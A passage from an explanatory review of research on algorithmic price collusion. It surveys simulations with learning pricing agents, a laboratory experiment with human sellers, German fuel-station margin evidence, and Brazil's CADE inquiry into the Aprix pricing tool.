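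Hansen and colleagues also looked at 830 popular products on Amazon. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the top two sellers' prices moved more closely together and were higher relative to those of other sellers. This matches the prediction, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism operates on Amazon, because the researchers could not see which algorithms the sellers used, if any, or what the sellers' costs were.

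### Demand models that leave out the rival

Sellers can make a similar mistake without treating each price as a separate experiment. Many estimate a demand curve from their own past prices and sales, charge the price it predicts will be most profitable, and repeat this with the new data.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, give a simple market in which to see the problem. There are no costs, and a seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells

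q = 1 − p + 0.5r

The competitive price is 2/3 and the monopoly price is 1. Suppose that the two sellers' prices have always been equal. Each seller's records then follow q = 1 − 0.5p, because whenever one seller raised its price, the other did too, which sent some customers back to the first. Demand therefore looks half as sensitive to price as it is. The price that maximises p × (1 − 0.5p) is 1, so both sellers charge the monopoly price.

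At a price of 1, each seller expects to sell half a unit and does, so nothing in its data contradicts its model. But if the rival stays at 1, the seller's best price is 0.75, which would raise its profit from 0.50 to 0.5625. This error is omitted-variable bias, because the model leaves out the rival's price. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) derive the same bias for their bandit sellers in an online appendix.

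Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt showed in 2015 that sellers who price this way can end up below, at or above the competitive price. According to Baek and colleagues, the three constructed, for each target price, a short price history that keeps the sellers at that price. This shows which prices can last, but not which ones the sellers are likely to reach.

Baek and colleagues therefore start the sellers with a period of independent random prices. Because these prices are uncorrelated, each seller's first estimate of how sensitive demand is to its price is about right. If both sellers average 0.50 in this period, each then raises its price to about 0.625, the best response to 0.50. Their data now contain a joint price rise. Each seller's sales fall less than they would if it had raised its price alone, so demand looks less sensitive, and both raise their prices further. If both start at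 0.80, they cut their prices together instead. The cuts bring in fewer buyers than the sellers expected, so they stop cutting before they reach the competitive price.

High prices are guaranteed in the long run if every seller's average starting price is above its best response to the others' average, or if every seller's is below it. Starting averages of 0.75 and 0.85 meet this condition, while 0.50 and 0.80 do not. If sellers' starting averages are drawn at random from the same range around the competitive price, at least 37.5% of pairs in this market and at least 41% of groups of five meet the condition. Adding sellers therefore does not necessarily prevent high prices, in contrast to the results for Q-learners and bandits.

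The final price can depend on the sellers' starting prices. Baek and colleagues prove this for sellers with equal average starting prices, in the limit of very little random variation and a very long run. If the average is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, both sellers end at the monopoly price. If it is between the two, they stay where they started. The pattern is less clear in shorter simulations. When both sellers started just below the competitive price, at 0.66, about a quarter of runs stayed near the competitive price and the rest went close to the monopoly price.

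The researchers also simulated landlords in a model of the Greater Boston rental market, with varied apartments and a more realistic demand curve. Rents again rose above the competitive level for a broad range of starting conditions, especially when landlords began with similar rents that were all above or all below that level. Each simulated landlord learned only from its own data, and the landlords shared no software.

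### Sellers that keep experimenting

In Baek and colleagues' model, sellers experiment only at the start. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) let sellers add a random amount to their prices in every period. The paper compares "oblivious" sellers, who leave rivals' prices out of their demand models, with "informed" sellers, who include them.

If oblivious sellers experiment less and less over time, their average prices settle, but chance determines where. The limit has to satisfy only two equations in four unknowns (the two average prices and two measures of how closely the prices have moved together), so a range of prices is possible. In one simulated market, with a competitive price of 1.56 and a monopoly price of about 2.08, most runs ended above the competitive price when the two sellers experimented equally. When one experimented much more than the other,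 prices clustered around the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi conclude that near-monopoly outcomes are brittle and unlikely in practice without explicit coordination.

The seller that varies its price more has an advantage. Its price changes are so large that its rival's changes hardly distort its estimates, so it learns how sensitive its demand is to price and learns to price well. The other seller's estimates remain biased, and it keeps losing profit. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than its rival. If both keep experimenting heavily, prices end up scattered around the competitive level, and the random pricing continues to reduce both sellers' profits.

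An informed seller avoids this contest because it can separate its rival's effect on demand from its own. Wu and Zeevi find that informed sellers earn more than oblivious ones in the same market and that prices become competitive. If sellers choose their models strategically, the only equilibrium is for all of them to be informed.

This last result assumes that oblivious sellers keep experimenting without cutting back. Two sellers that both experimented briefly and then stopped could earn more than the competitive profit, as the sellers in Baek and colleagues' paper did. The two papers are consistent, but they have different implications for real markets. Which one applies depends on how long firms keep testing prices, and neither paper provides evidence on that.

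### High prices without threats or mistakes

In the cases so far, at least one seller has always missed a chance to earn more. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can arise without threats and without any seller missing such a chance. The proof relies on regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. A "no-regret" algorithm makes the average regret per period shrink to zero, whatever the rival does.

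One seller enters the market first with a no-regret algorithm. The second then chooses a way of pricing that earns it a good profit against that algorithm. The second seller can draw each price from a fixed probability distribution, without reacting to anything. By the theorem, both sellers will then earn a substantial part of the monopoly revenue.

Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, buyers pay at most 1, and the cheaper seller gets the whole market. The second seller tosses a coin each period and charges either 1 or 0.45. The first seller can charge 0.44 and always win, or charge 0.99 and win half the time. The higher price earns about 0.495 on average, compared with 0.44, so if the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, it learns to charge 0.99. The second seller wins the other half of the time and earns 0.225 on average. Buyers pay 0.72 on average, although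 competition would bring the price close to zero.

The second seller could undercut 0.99 in every period, but the first seller's algorithm would then learn to charge less, and they would end up in a price war. The lottery is better for the second seller than this. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that some such pairs of algorithms are in equilibrium, meaning neither seller would gain by switching to any other algorithm. Their proofs guarantee only a small share of monopoly revenue, but their numerical results suggest that the actual share is at least 74%.

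The second seller sets its prices by lottery, so it cannot punish anyone. The first seller's algorithm does lower its price if it keeps losing sales, and this prospect deters the second seller from undercutting it all the time. That could be called an implicit threat, but a definition of punishment that included it would also cover ordinary competition, because any sensible program would adapt in the same way. The result also depends on the two sellers behaving differently. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that this simple market becomes competitive when both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that favour the prices with the best average record.

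### Does it matter whether the collusion is genuine?

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices "genuine" collusion if a reward-punishment scheme supports them, and "spurious" collusion if the algorithms are just missing opportunities to earn more. In their view, Asker and colleagues' asynchronous agents and Banchio and Mantegazza's coupled agents are spurious colluders.

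To find out what causes spurious collusion, they simulated a market like Asker and colleagues', with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Memoryless agents with optimistic starting estimates again ended at high prices, while those that explored at random almost always charged about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents that explored at random but had a memory and enough patience again learned to punish price cuts, and they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit.

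Calvano and colleagues conclude that spurious collusion seems to come from optimistic initialisation. That explains Asker and colleagues' result well, but it doesn't explain every case. Baek and colleagues' sellers have no optimistic estimates and start with random prices, yet their prices still end up too high because they ignore the rival and stop experimenting.

The two kinds of collusion can also occur together. When Asker and colleagues gave their agents a memory and made them care about future profits, even the synchronous agents priced above the competitive level, though well below the asynchronous ones. Part of the increase came from behavior that worked like a threat, but they compared these agents with others that could not react to past prices and attributed a significant part to something other than punishment.

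A given high price harms buyers equally whether the collusion is spurious or sustained by a threat of punishment. Spurious collusion is not necessarily milder, since Asker and colleagues found a median price of 8.34, nearly 80% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. It would be better for buyers only if it ended sooner, which depends on whether firms notice the mistake and want to correct it.

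Some of these mistakes would be easy to notice. Hansen and colleagues' sellers give up 19% of their attainable profit when noise is low, and in Asker and colleagues' study, either of two sellers charging 8 could nearly double its immediate profit by cutting its price slightly. Other mistakes are too small for any firm to detect in real sales data. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained more advanced neural-network agents and found punishments strong enough to make one-period price changes unprofitable in 36% of cases. In the other cases, a seller could typically have gained only hundredths of a percent by changing its price.

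A firm that does notice may still hesitate to replace its program. If one of Asker and colleagues' sellers installed a better program, it would profit for a while by undercutting its rival. But if the rival then upgraded too, each seller's profit per period would fall from about 3.2 to less than 0.07. A manager who foresees this has a reason to keep the bad program, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms might therefore be "willfully misspecified". Such collusion is no longer clearly spurious, because the manager's fear of the rival's response now supports the high price, but inspecting the software would not reveal that fear.

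Whether firms would hold back depends on what they can change. In Wu and Zeevi's model, they can switch to a better demand model, and competition returns. Conjeaud lets the owners of memoryless Q-learners choose only how much their programs explore, and proves that in every equilibrium both owners earn more than the competitive profit. An owner can guarantee this by choosing a program that never explores. Against a rival that explores, such a program settles on the competitive action and gains whenever the rival tries a more cooperative one. If neither program explores, both owners earn more than the competitive profit on average. In simulations, the owners choose more exploration than would maximise their joint profit, which weakens the collusion but doesn't end it.

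The distinction between genuine and spurious collusion matters most when choosing a remedy. Better learning, through counterfactual updating, continued experiments or a demand model that includes the rival, can cure only spurious collusion. Some of these remedies may even help genuine collusion, since an agent that observes its rival's prices to estimate demand correctly also has the information it needs to punish a price cut. A ban on punishment strategies would not affect sellers that merely ignore each other, and a test for retaliation alone would not detect them.

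## Does the effect survive better learners and less tidy markets?

Most of the simulated sellers described so far were identical table-based learners that trained together for a very long time in a market that never changed. Calvano and colleagues varied the costs, the demand and the number of sellers, but their competing agents always ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Later researchers have changed the learning method, the market, and the way firms use the programs.

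### Neural networks instead of tables

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares tabular Q-learning with two common deep methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each price, as Q-learning does, but learns from random samples of stored experience. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, in small steps.

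Two copies of each method compete in each of three markets. The first is the standard duopoly. In the second, the goods are identical and cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller serves everyone. The competitive price is therefore 0, and the monopoly price is 0.5. The third market is the same as the second, except that neither seller can supply more than 0.6 units. The sellers choose among 15 prices, and the profit gains below are approximate averages over 20 runs.

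| Market | Tabular | DQN | PPO | Highest one-round equilibrium with 15 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard duopoly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Identical goods | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Identical goods, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The last column follows from the demand rules if the 15 prices are evenly spaced. It matters because Deng and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the competitive price for sellers who can charge any amount. With identical goods, the lowest available price above cost is 1/14. If both sellers charge it, neither gains by changing its price alone, yet each earns 27% of the monopoly profit. A profit gain of 0.27 is therefore compatible with ordinary competition in that market.

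By this standard, the deep learners competed in the first two markets, and only the tabular agents were clearly above the competitive level. The profit gains from the third market say little about any of the methods. (The tabular agents' prices there did cluster near the monopoly price, so they had not simply settled on the one-round equilibrium.)

The researchers think that tabular agents collude more because they learn immediately from the latest period, which lets a pair settle on a high price. A DQN learns from random samples of old experience, which would disrupt this. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by turning the sampling off. PPO, which does not learn from stored experience, also priced even lower than DQN in two of the three markets. The researchers trained the deep learners for 100,000 periods and the tabular ones for a million, and did not tune the networks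 for each method.

Other work with deep learners suggests the opposite. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) describes a 2021 study by Hettich that put DQN agents into the standard duopoly and found high prices, which essentially disappeared once there were ten sellers. The same method in the same market has therefore produced both outcomes, so we can predict little from knowing that agents use deep learning unless we also know the settings. Frick's neural-network agents, described in the previous section, learned effective punishments in about a third of cases.

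Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, found collusion in a market where, in theory, it should be impossible. Their sellers resemble airlines. Each has a fixed number of seats to sell before a departure date, and sees the latest prices and the seats remaining. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so both sellers should undercut then. Since they will undercut in the last period anyway, neither can use it to threaten punishment for a price cut in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. But the agents sell the same flight repeatedly during training, and both PPO and DQN agents learned to price above the competitive level and to punish price cuts. They priced competitively only when the researchers deliberately made the learning targets unstable.

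The competitive benchmark here is a pair of policies for the whole selling period, chosen so that neither seller can earn more by changing its policy alone. The index built on it also differs from the usual profit gain, because it is lower when the sellers' gains are unequal. If both sellers have a profit gain of 0.1, the index is 0.1. If one has −0.1 and the other 0.3, the average is still 0.1, but the index is only about 0.01.

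Pai and colleagues, citing a workshop version of the study, are not persuaded by the punishments. They describe the reactions to forced price cuts as mild and almost neutral for profit. A reaction that barely reduces the undercutter's profit is a poor deterrent, so there is stronger evidence that prices are high than there is for why. The two teams also disagree about an earlier paper, by Deng and colleagues in 2024. Friedrich and colleagues cite it as evidence that PPO can learn to collude, while Pai and colleagues cite it for deep learners that ended in competitive prices or unstable cycles.

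### Exploiting a seller that has stopped learning

A firm that installs a better program will often face a rival whose program has already settled on a pricing policy. Deng and colleagues simulated this by training pairs of tabular agents in the standard duopoly, freezing one agent's policy and letting a new deep learner play against it. The frozen agent kept charging about 1.75 to 1.80, while the newcomer settled at about 1.60. At prices of 1.60 and 1.80, the demand formula gives the newcomer a profit of 0.363 per period, more than it would earn if both charged the monopoly price. The frozen agent earns 0.218, slightly less than the competitive profit.

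The newcomer earned roughly a quarter more than a tabular agent typically earned with its own training partner. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Calvano and colleagues that an agent could gain only about 0.2% by switching to its best response. One possible reason is that these tabular agents had not finished learning to punish, since they trained for a fixed million periods whether or not their policies had stopped changing.

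One seller can take advantage of another even when both use the same algorithm. When Deng and colleagues gave two tabular agents different learning rates, the faster learner generally charged less and earned more, especially when the rates were far apart. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, varied how quickly each agent stopped exploring. The agent that explored for longer earned more, because it was still learning after its rival's behaviour had become predictable. They conclude that it is difficult for both sellers to earn high profits unless their settings match, which competitors would have trouble arranging without an agreement.

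They then built a DQN agent meant to overcome this problem. It enters a market where a tabular incumbent already operates and records 4,000 observations of that market. It then learns from a mixture of those records and the latest 400, relying more on the recent ones when its profit falls. When the incumbent suddenly dropped its price to just above the competitive level, the newcomer cut its own price at once, and it adapted again after the incumbent raised its price back up. Tabular agents had responded poorly to a similar change.

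Grondin and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that slightly more complex algorithms make collusion viable in realistic conditions. They tested two versions of a newcomer against an incumbent algorithm. One maximised its own profit and exploited the incumbent. The other produced high profits for both sellers, but its programmers had included the rival's market share in its reward. It is a concern that a firm could write such a reward without consulting anyone, but the experiment does not show that an agent rewarded only for its own profit would also produce high profits for both sellers.

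### Shocks and uneven timing

Real costs and demand fluctuate, which could make it harder for sellers to coordinate. Ballestero (2026) added random production costs to Klein's market, where sellers take turns setting prices, and Conjeaud and colleagues list this among the extensions that suggest the effect is robust. Pai and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment in which demand shocks made it hard to tell whether a rival had cut its price. Given enough time, Q-learners still reached supracompetitive prices, though they now also started price wars after unfavourable demand shocks.

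The timing of price changes seems to matter more. Conjeaud and colleagues let each seller update its price at random moments. Whenever one seller updates, the other also updates with probability q. At q = 1 they always update together, as in most earlier simulations, and at q = 0 their timing is independent.

For Q-learners without memory, collusion disappeared as q fell. With the 20 prices in this experiment, a one-round equilibrium can have a profit gain of up to 0.043, and the agents' gain at q = 0 was about that size. Memoryless agents like Alice and Bob keep cooperating only because they switch back from defection at nearly the same time. If only Alice can move, she returns to cooperation alone, earns little because Bob is still defecting, and goes back to defecting. In a separate run, two agents cooperated on and off for 100,000 simultaneous updates. After the researchers made the timing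 independent, the agents soon defected most of the time.

Agents with a memory did better, but only if they could see the rival's current price when choosing their own. Their profit gain then stayed very high even at q = 0, and they still punished price cuts. Other agents saw the rival's average price since their own last update. At low values of q, they earned barely more than agents choosing at random and hardly punished price cuts. This part of the study rests on only ten runs per setting, but the contrast is large. It also fits Klein's results, since his sellers never move at the same time but always see the rival's current price.

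Deng and colleagues found something similar when they hid the rival's price altogether. Tabular agents that remembered only their own last one or two prices ended near the competitive price, but those that remembered three priced higher again, so hiding the rival's price does not reliably prevent high prices.

### Would firms choose programs that collude?

Even if two programs can collude, a firm might do better with a program that exploits its rival's. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, treat the choice of program as a game, which they call a meta-game. Each firm picks a type of pretrained policy and a learning rate, which determines how fast the policy adapts once in use. The program then competes against one it did not train with.

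The researchers created the policies by training 500 pairs of Q-learners in the standard duopoly, then sorted them by how well each did with its training partner and against a best response. "Colluding" policies do well with their partner but are easy to exploit, "robust colluding" policies do well on both measures, and "less colluding" policies earn little from cooperation. These policies, together with randomly initialised ones and learning rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, gave each firm ten options. The researchers simulated every pairing for 10,000 periods, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes, and looked for equilibria, where neither firm would gain by switching to another option.

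When both firms have unit costs of 1, there is one equilibrium in which both choose a colluding policy that adapts quickly, and the profit gain is about 70%. In another, they choose at random between colluding and robust colluding policies, and the gain is about 50%. Pairs that had trained together could exceed 80%. So collusion is weaker between unfamiliar rivals but still occurs, and firms can have good reason to choose programs that collude. This also answers part of the objection about slow learning, since the programs reach high profits within months of deployment. But Luo and colleagues assume that the training beforehand costs nothing.

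The result is sensitive to conditions. When both firms' costs fall to 0.8, there is only one equilibrium in which neither firm randomises, and in it both choose a policy that colludes less and adapts slowly. In a mixed equilibrium, however, the firms still choose robust colluding policies with high probability. Profit gains are also lower over shorter periods and when the agents start with pessimistic estimates of what they can earn.

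Unequal costs weaken collusion the most. With costs of 1 and 0.8, the low-cost firm chooses only less collusive policies, and collusion does not persist. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 76% with a larger cost difference, but their agents shared the same settings and had trained together. When firms can choose their policies, the low-cost firm has more to gain from competing.

These equilibria hold only when firms choose among the ten options. Every option in this part of the study is a tabular Q-learner, and each firm knows the other's costs. Deng and colleagues' deep learners easily exploited a frozen tabular agent, so adding a deep learner to the options might upset the collusive equilibria. Luo and colleagues ran separate games for UCB bandits and language models but mostly left games between different kinds of algorithm to later work. In the one comparison they report,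 a randomly initialised Q-learner was a best response to most of the UCB strategies, which casts doubt on whether firms would keep using UCB.

### When people can overrule the program

Firms also have managers, who may not trust the software. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory experiment with 300 participants who played firms in two-seller markets. Sixty simulated buyers bought from the cheaper seller at any price up to 4. Sellers had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Prices of 0, 1 and 2 were all competitive equilibria of a single round, and 4 was the monopoly price. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing, and everyone played five games with changing partners.

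A third of the participants set prices themselves. Another third could let an algorithm set all their prices for a whole game, and the rest could get price recommendations from it, which they were free to override. The algorithm was a trained Q-learner whose policy no longer changed. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the last round or if both charged 1, and otherwise it charges 1. Two copies always stay at the monopoly price, and no one can earn more against it than by charging 4 too. All participants had practised against the algorithm, and those who could use it had also seen how much it earned in an earlier experiment.

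Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and whether they could override it. Adoption was higher when participants could override it, and declined over time in both groups. The table gives the average price buyers paid.

| | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation available | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations available | 2.09 | 2.22 |

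Access to a collusive algorithm raised prices only in the first game, and only with full delegation. By the fifth game, prices were significantly lower in both algorithm groups than among people without an algorithm.

With full delegation, the main trouble came from markets where only one seller used the algorithm. In 44 of 127 such markets, the human seller alternated between undercutting the algorithm and making peace with it. By charging 3 against the algorithm's 4, the human wins all 60 buyers and earns 180. In the next round, the algorithm punishes by charging 1, the human also charges 1, and each earns 30. The algorithm then goes back to 4 and the cycle repeats. The human averages 105 per round, less than the 120 from steady cooperation, while the algorithm's owner averages only 15. Normann and colleagues argue that the undercutters understood this and cared more about beating their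 opponent than about the money. Owners who had been undercut this way had good reason not to delegate again.

When the algorithm recommended prices, most participants adopted it but often ignored its recommendations. When it recommended the punishment price of 1, they charged more in 32% to 43% of cases, perhaps because punishing looked costly. But the algorithm returns to a price of 4 only after both sellers have charged 1, so a seller who refused to punish prolonged the punishment. Some punishments lasted up to 21 rounds.

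The people in the comparison group, who priced on their own, were themselves colluding. They reached an average price of 3.12, well above every competitive price, and even the lowest average in the fifth game was above 2. The experiment shows that a collusive algorithm can do worse than people who have learned to cooperate, not that it makes a market competitive. The effect could be larger in markets where the sellers would otherwise compete. It would probably also be larger where firms delegate fully and keep doing so, since two participants who had both delegated always charged 4.

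### What remains in dispute

Pai and colleagues argue that the existence, convergence and identification of collusion among learning agents are all "far from settled". On convergence, there is no general theorem for where independent learners will end up, so each result depends on the settings the researchers tried. On existence and identification, they apply Harrington's strict definition, which requires a reward-punishment scheme. In their table of nine studies, six forced a price cut to observe the response, and only three of those are marked "yes" for punishment, with or without a footnote.

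Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that tabular agents also cut their prices when a rival raises its own, and Grondin and colleagues saw the same thing. A sensible cartel member would welcome a price rise, so this strengthens the suspicion that the agents respond to anything unfamiliar with a low price.

The critique, a draft from December 2025, overstates its case in places. It concludes that only tabular agents that price simultaneously show credible punishment, but in its own table, Klein's turn-taking sellers also punish when there are few prices. Frick's later results with neural networks are also evidence against its claim that deep learners' high prices are typically a by-product of unstable learning. It fairly objects that many researchers measure prices and then report collusion. This objection applies to Deng and colleagues, who never forced an agent to cut its price to test whether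 the others would punish it.

The experiments suggest that collusion weakens when sellers cannot see each other's current prices, when their costs or learning speeds differ, when one keeps learning after the other has stopped, and when people can step in. Online sellers can often see each other's current prices, but their costs are rarely identical. Weaker collusion doesn't always bring prices down to the competitive level. When the deep learners exploited a rival that had stopped learning, buyers still paid about 1.60 to one seller and 1.80 to the other, in a market where the competitive price is 1.473.

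## What happened to margins when fuel stations adopted pricing software?

The best field evidence on pricing software comes from fuel stations, largely because researchers can see their prices. German stations have had to report price changes to a public database in near real time since 2013. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) describes a market in which six companies make 84% of sales. Pump prices there jump and then fall gradually, a cycle that used to occur once a day and now occurs seven or eight times a day.

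Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these price reports in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first study of how the wide adoption of pricing software affected competition in a real market. They measured each station's margin as the pump price without value-added tax minus the regional wholesale price. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, give the main figures from its final version in an article with the same title.

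The software became widely available in Germany in 2017. The Danish company a2i Systems sold one such program, Pricecast Fuel. According to a 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues, the program first trains on a station's past sales, rivals' prices and conditions such as the weather. It then sets prices to maximise the station's profit and keeps learning from the resulting sales. Vendors say most customers let such programs run without human intervention.

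### Working out who had the software

No public record shows which stations use pricing software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden, lasting changes in how a station priced, known as structural breaks. They looked for breaks in four markers:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded when a rival changed its price
- how strongly it reacted to shocks in the price of crude oil
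- how strongly it reacted to shocks in the local weather

For each station and marker, they tested every week as a possible break by measuring how much better the data fit two separate patterns, one before that week and one after, than a single pattern throughout. The week with the largest improvement was the best candidate. A station counted as an adopter if the best candidates for at least two of the four markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this criterion.

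A new manager or a new competitor could cause a break in one marker, so the researchers required breaks in two. Most breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when vendors' promotional material suggests the software became widely available. Chance breaks would have been spread more evenly over the years.

The method could still mistake a station without software for an adopter if it began changing prices more often to keep up with a rival that had the software. The researchers reply in their draft that in many markets with two stations, only one shows the breaks. This makes widespread error unlikely, but in some pairs where both stations appear to use software, one may have a manager who sets prices without it.

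### Separating the software from the stations that chose it

Stations choose whether to adopt the software, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. A station with a capable manager might buy the software but would have earned higher margins anyway. Another station might buy it because its local market is getting tougher and its margins are falling, which would hide any benefit.

The researchers dealt with this by using an instrument, a variable that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection to the station's margin. They chose adoption by the brand's headquarters, because brands had previously helped stations pay for new technology such as electronic payments and could do the same for pricing software. Headquarters' decisions are not public either, so the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

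If 60% of one brand's stations adopt the software and only 5% of another's do, the first brand's headquarters probably supported it. That brand's stations are therefore more likely to have the software, whatever their managers or local markets are like. The researchers estimate the effect on margins using only the differences in adoption that a brand's adoption rate predicts.

This works only if the brand's decision affects margins through the software alone. It would fail if a brand that introduced software also changed its wholesale terms or told its stations to compete less aggressively. Comparing stations with and without local rivals offers some protection against the first problem, because new wholesale terms should affect both groups. The comparison offers less protection against the second, because an instruction to compete less aggressively would make no difference to a station without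 rivals.

As a check, the draft also uses the local availability and quality of broadband as an instrument, since most of the software runs in the cloud. The resulting estimates have the same sign but are about five times as large, which is a reason to be more confident about the direction of the effect than about its size.

### Margins rose where every station adopted

On average, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, according to Clark and Ershov. The average hides large differences between markets.

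| Stations in the local market | Stations that adopted | Effect on margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No increase |
| Two or three | Some | No increase |
| Two or three | All | Increase of almost 40% |

The last row compares these markets with markets of the same size where no station adopted. The size of the increase varies between accounts of the study. The 2020 draft used three markers and an eight-week window, classified about 30% of stations as adopters, and found an average increase of 9%. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted. The abstract for Ershov's 2024 talk, published by MSI, a marketing research institute, reports an increase of 30% for markets of two or three stations. In every account, margins rose only where all the stations had adopted, so that pattern is more secure than any one percentage.

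In the draft, the 28% increase is 2.2 cents per litre, which implies a normal margin of about 8 cents. An increase of almost 40% on the same margin would be about 3 cents. A driver would pay between €1.10 and €1.50 more for 50 litres, before tax.

Pricing software seems to have raised a station's margins only when its rivals had it too, which suggests that it softened competition. Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations with no local rivals, or at stations that were the only ones in their markets with the software. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better or following wholesale prices more closely, margins should have risen at those stations too.

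### Why the mechanism remains unknown

Several mechanisms from the simulations could produce this pattern. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have made linked mistakes, like the sellers whose demand models leave out the rival. A simple rule for matching rivals' prices could also weaken competition, and so could a vendor that designs the pricing for several competitors.

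In the draft, the researchers try to distinguish learned collusion from a failure to compete by looking at when margins rose. They reason that programs that cannot compete well would raise margins immediately, whereas programs that learn to collude would need time. Margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, so the researchers conclude that the programs learned to collude tacitly.

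The delay is weaker evidence of collusion than it seems, because mistakes can also take time to raise prices. Baek and colleagues' sellers raise their prices together over many rounds without ever learning to punish price cuts. The match the draft cites with Calvano and colleagues' simulations is also loose. Their agents needed about 850,000 periods at the midpoint of the parameter grid, which a station could reach in a year only by setting a price some 2,300 times a day. The commercial programs may well learn faster, since they start with historical data and use other learning methods, but we can't infer from the simulations that they should take a year.

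In markets where every station adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to respond to a rival's price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this pattern to both punishment strategies and price matching.

Some of this change arises because the researchers used a faster response to rivals as one of the four markers for identifying adopters. That does not explain why only the response to price cuts changed. But ordinary competitors also match rivals' price cuts, and nobody could test the German stations by forcing price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues did with their agents.

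The researchers also could not see which software each station used. If two competing stations both used Pricecast Fuel, they would be sharing pricing software, and the result would be little evidence of how separate learners behave. According to the draft, a2i advertised that it served several brands, but other vendors offered similar products. One was Kalibrate, a UK company whose fuel-pricing software is now the subject of a lawsuit in California.

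Harrington (2024) treats the German study as evidence about a2i's software, which he says German stations widely adopted. In the model from his earlier paper, *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (Harrington 2020), an outside developer's program weakens competition even when only one firm adopts it, and more so when more firms do. The large German margin increase where every station adopted fits this model, but the lack of any increase where only some adopted fits less well, although the effect there could be too small to detect.

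*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) repeats the draft's figures and concludes that they "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. That goes further than the evidence allows. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any vendor or fuel brand in the study. They ask competition authorities to take a census of fuel-pricing software, which would show whether rivals were using the same program.

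### Brazil's inquiry into Aprix

The vendor is known in a Brazilian case. On 19 November 2024, the country's competition authority, CADE, opened proceedings over Aprix, a pricing tool made by Intelprice and used by fuel stations in several cities. CADE is also investigating a trade association that allegedly recommended the software to its members. *Aprix's pricing software under scrutiny by Brazil CADE* (Baumert, 2024) identifies the association as Minaspetro, which represents fuel retailers in the state of Minas Gerais.

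*Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes how Aprix works. Aprix collects pump prices from public sources and combines them with each client's costs and sales, which it takes from the station's management software. It then recommends a price for the day, which the station's manager has to approve. By June 2022, it was monitoring more than 20,000 stations.

Aprix was open about wanting to avoid price wars. In one brochure, it explained the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off, and offered its software as a way for stations to escape it. In a webinar, it told clients, "Lowering price almost never pays off. Resist!" According to CADE, the company says its software keeps station owners from making individual pricing decisions, which avoids price disputes and sharp price drops.

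CADE's economists estimated the effect on prices in a technical note, which Oliveira Neto summarises. Using weekly prices from January 2015 to May 2022, they compared how much prices changed at Aprix's clients with how much they changed at other stations in the same municipality, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if the average price rose from R$4.00 to R$4.53 at the clients and from R$4.00 to R$4.50 at the other stations, the estimated effect would be R$0.03.

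| Fuel | Estimated increase per litre | Share of the earlier price |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol | About R$0.02 to R$0.03 | 0.5% to 0.8% |
| Ethanol | About R$0.02 to R$0.03 | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| Diesel | R$0.01 to R$0.04 | 0.3% to 1.3% |

The economists found no consistent effect on compressed natural gas, for which their data were few and patchy. They called the other effects low, though statistically significant. They warned that higher average prices at Aprix's clients do not imply that the software caused them, because other factors can influence prices. The method assumes that without the software, prices at the two groups of stations would have moved in parallel. The economists also lacked exact adoption dates, so they treated early 2020 as the start for all clients because the company reportedly grew its client base by 500% that year.

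The Brazilian effects look much smaller than the German ones partly because they are percentages of pump prices, not margins. If a station's margin were a tenth of the pump price, a price increase of 0.5% to 0.8% would raise the margin by 5% to 8%.

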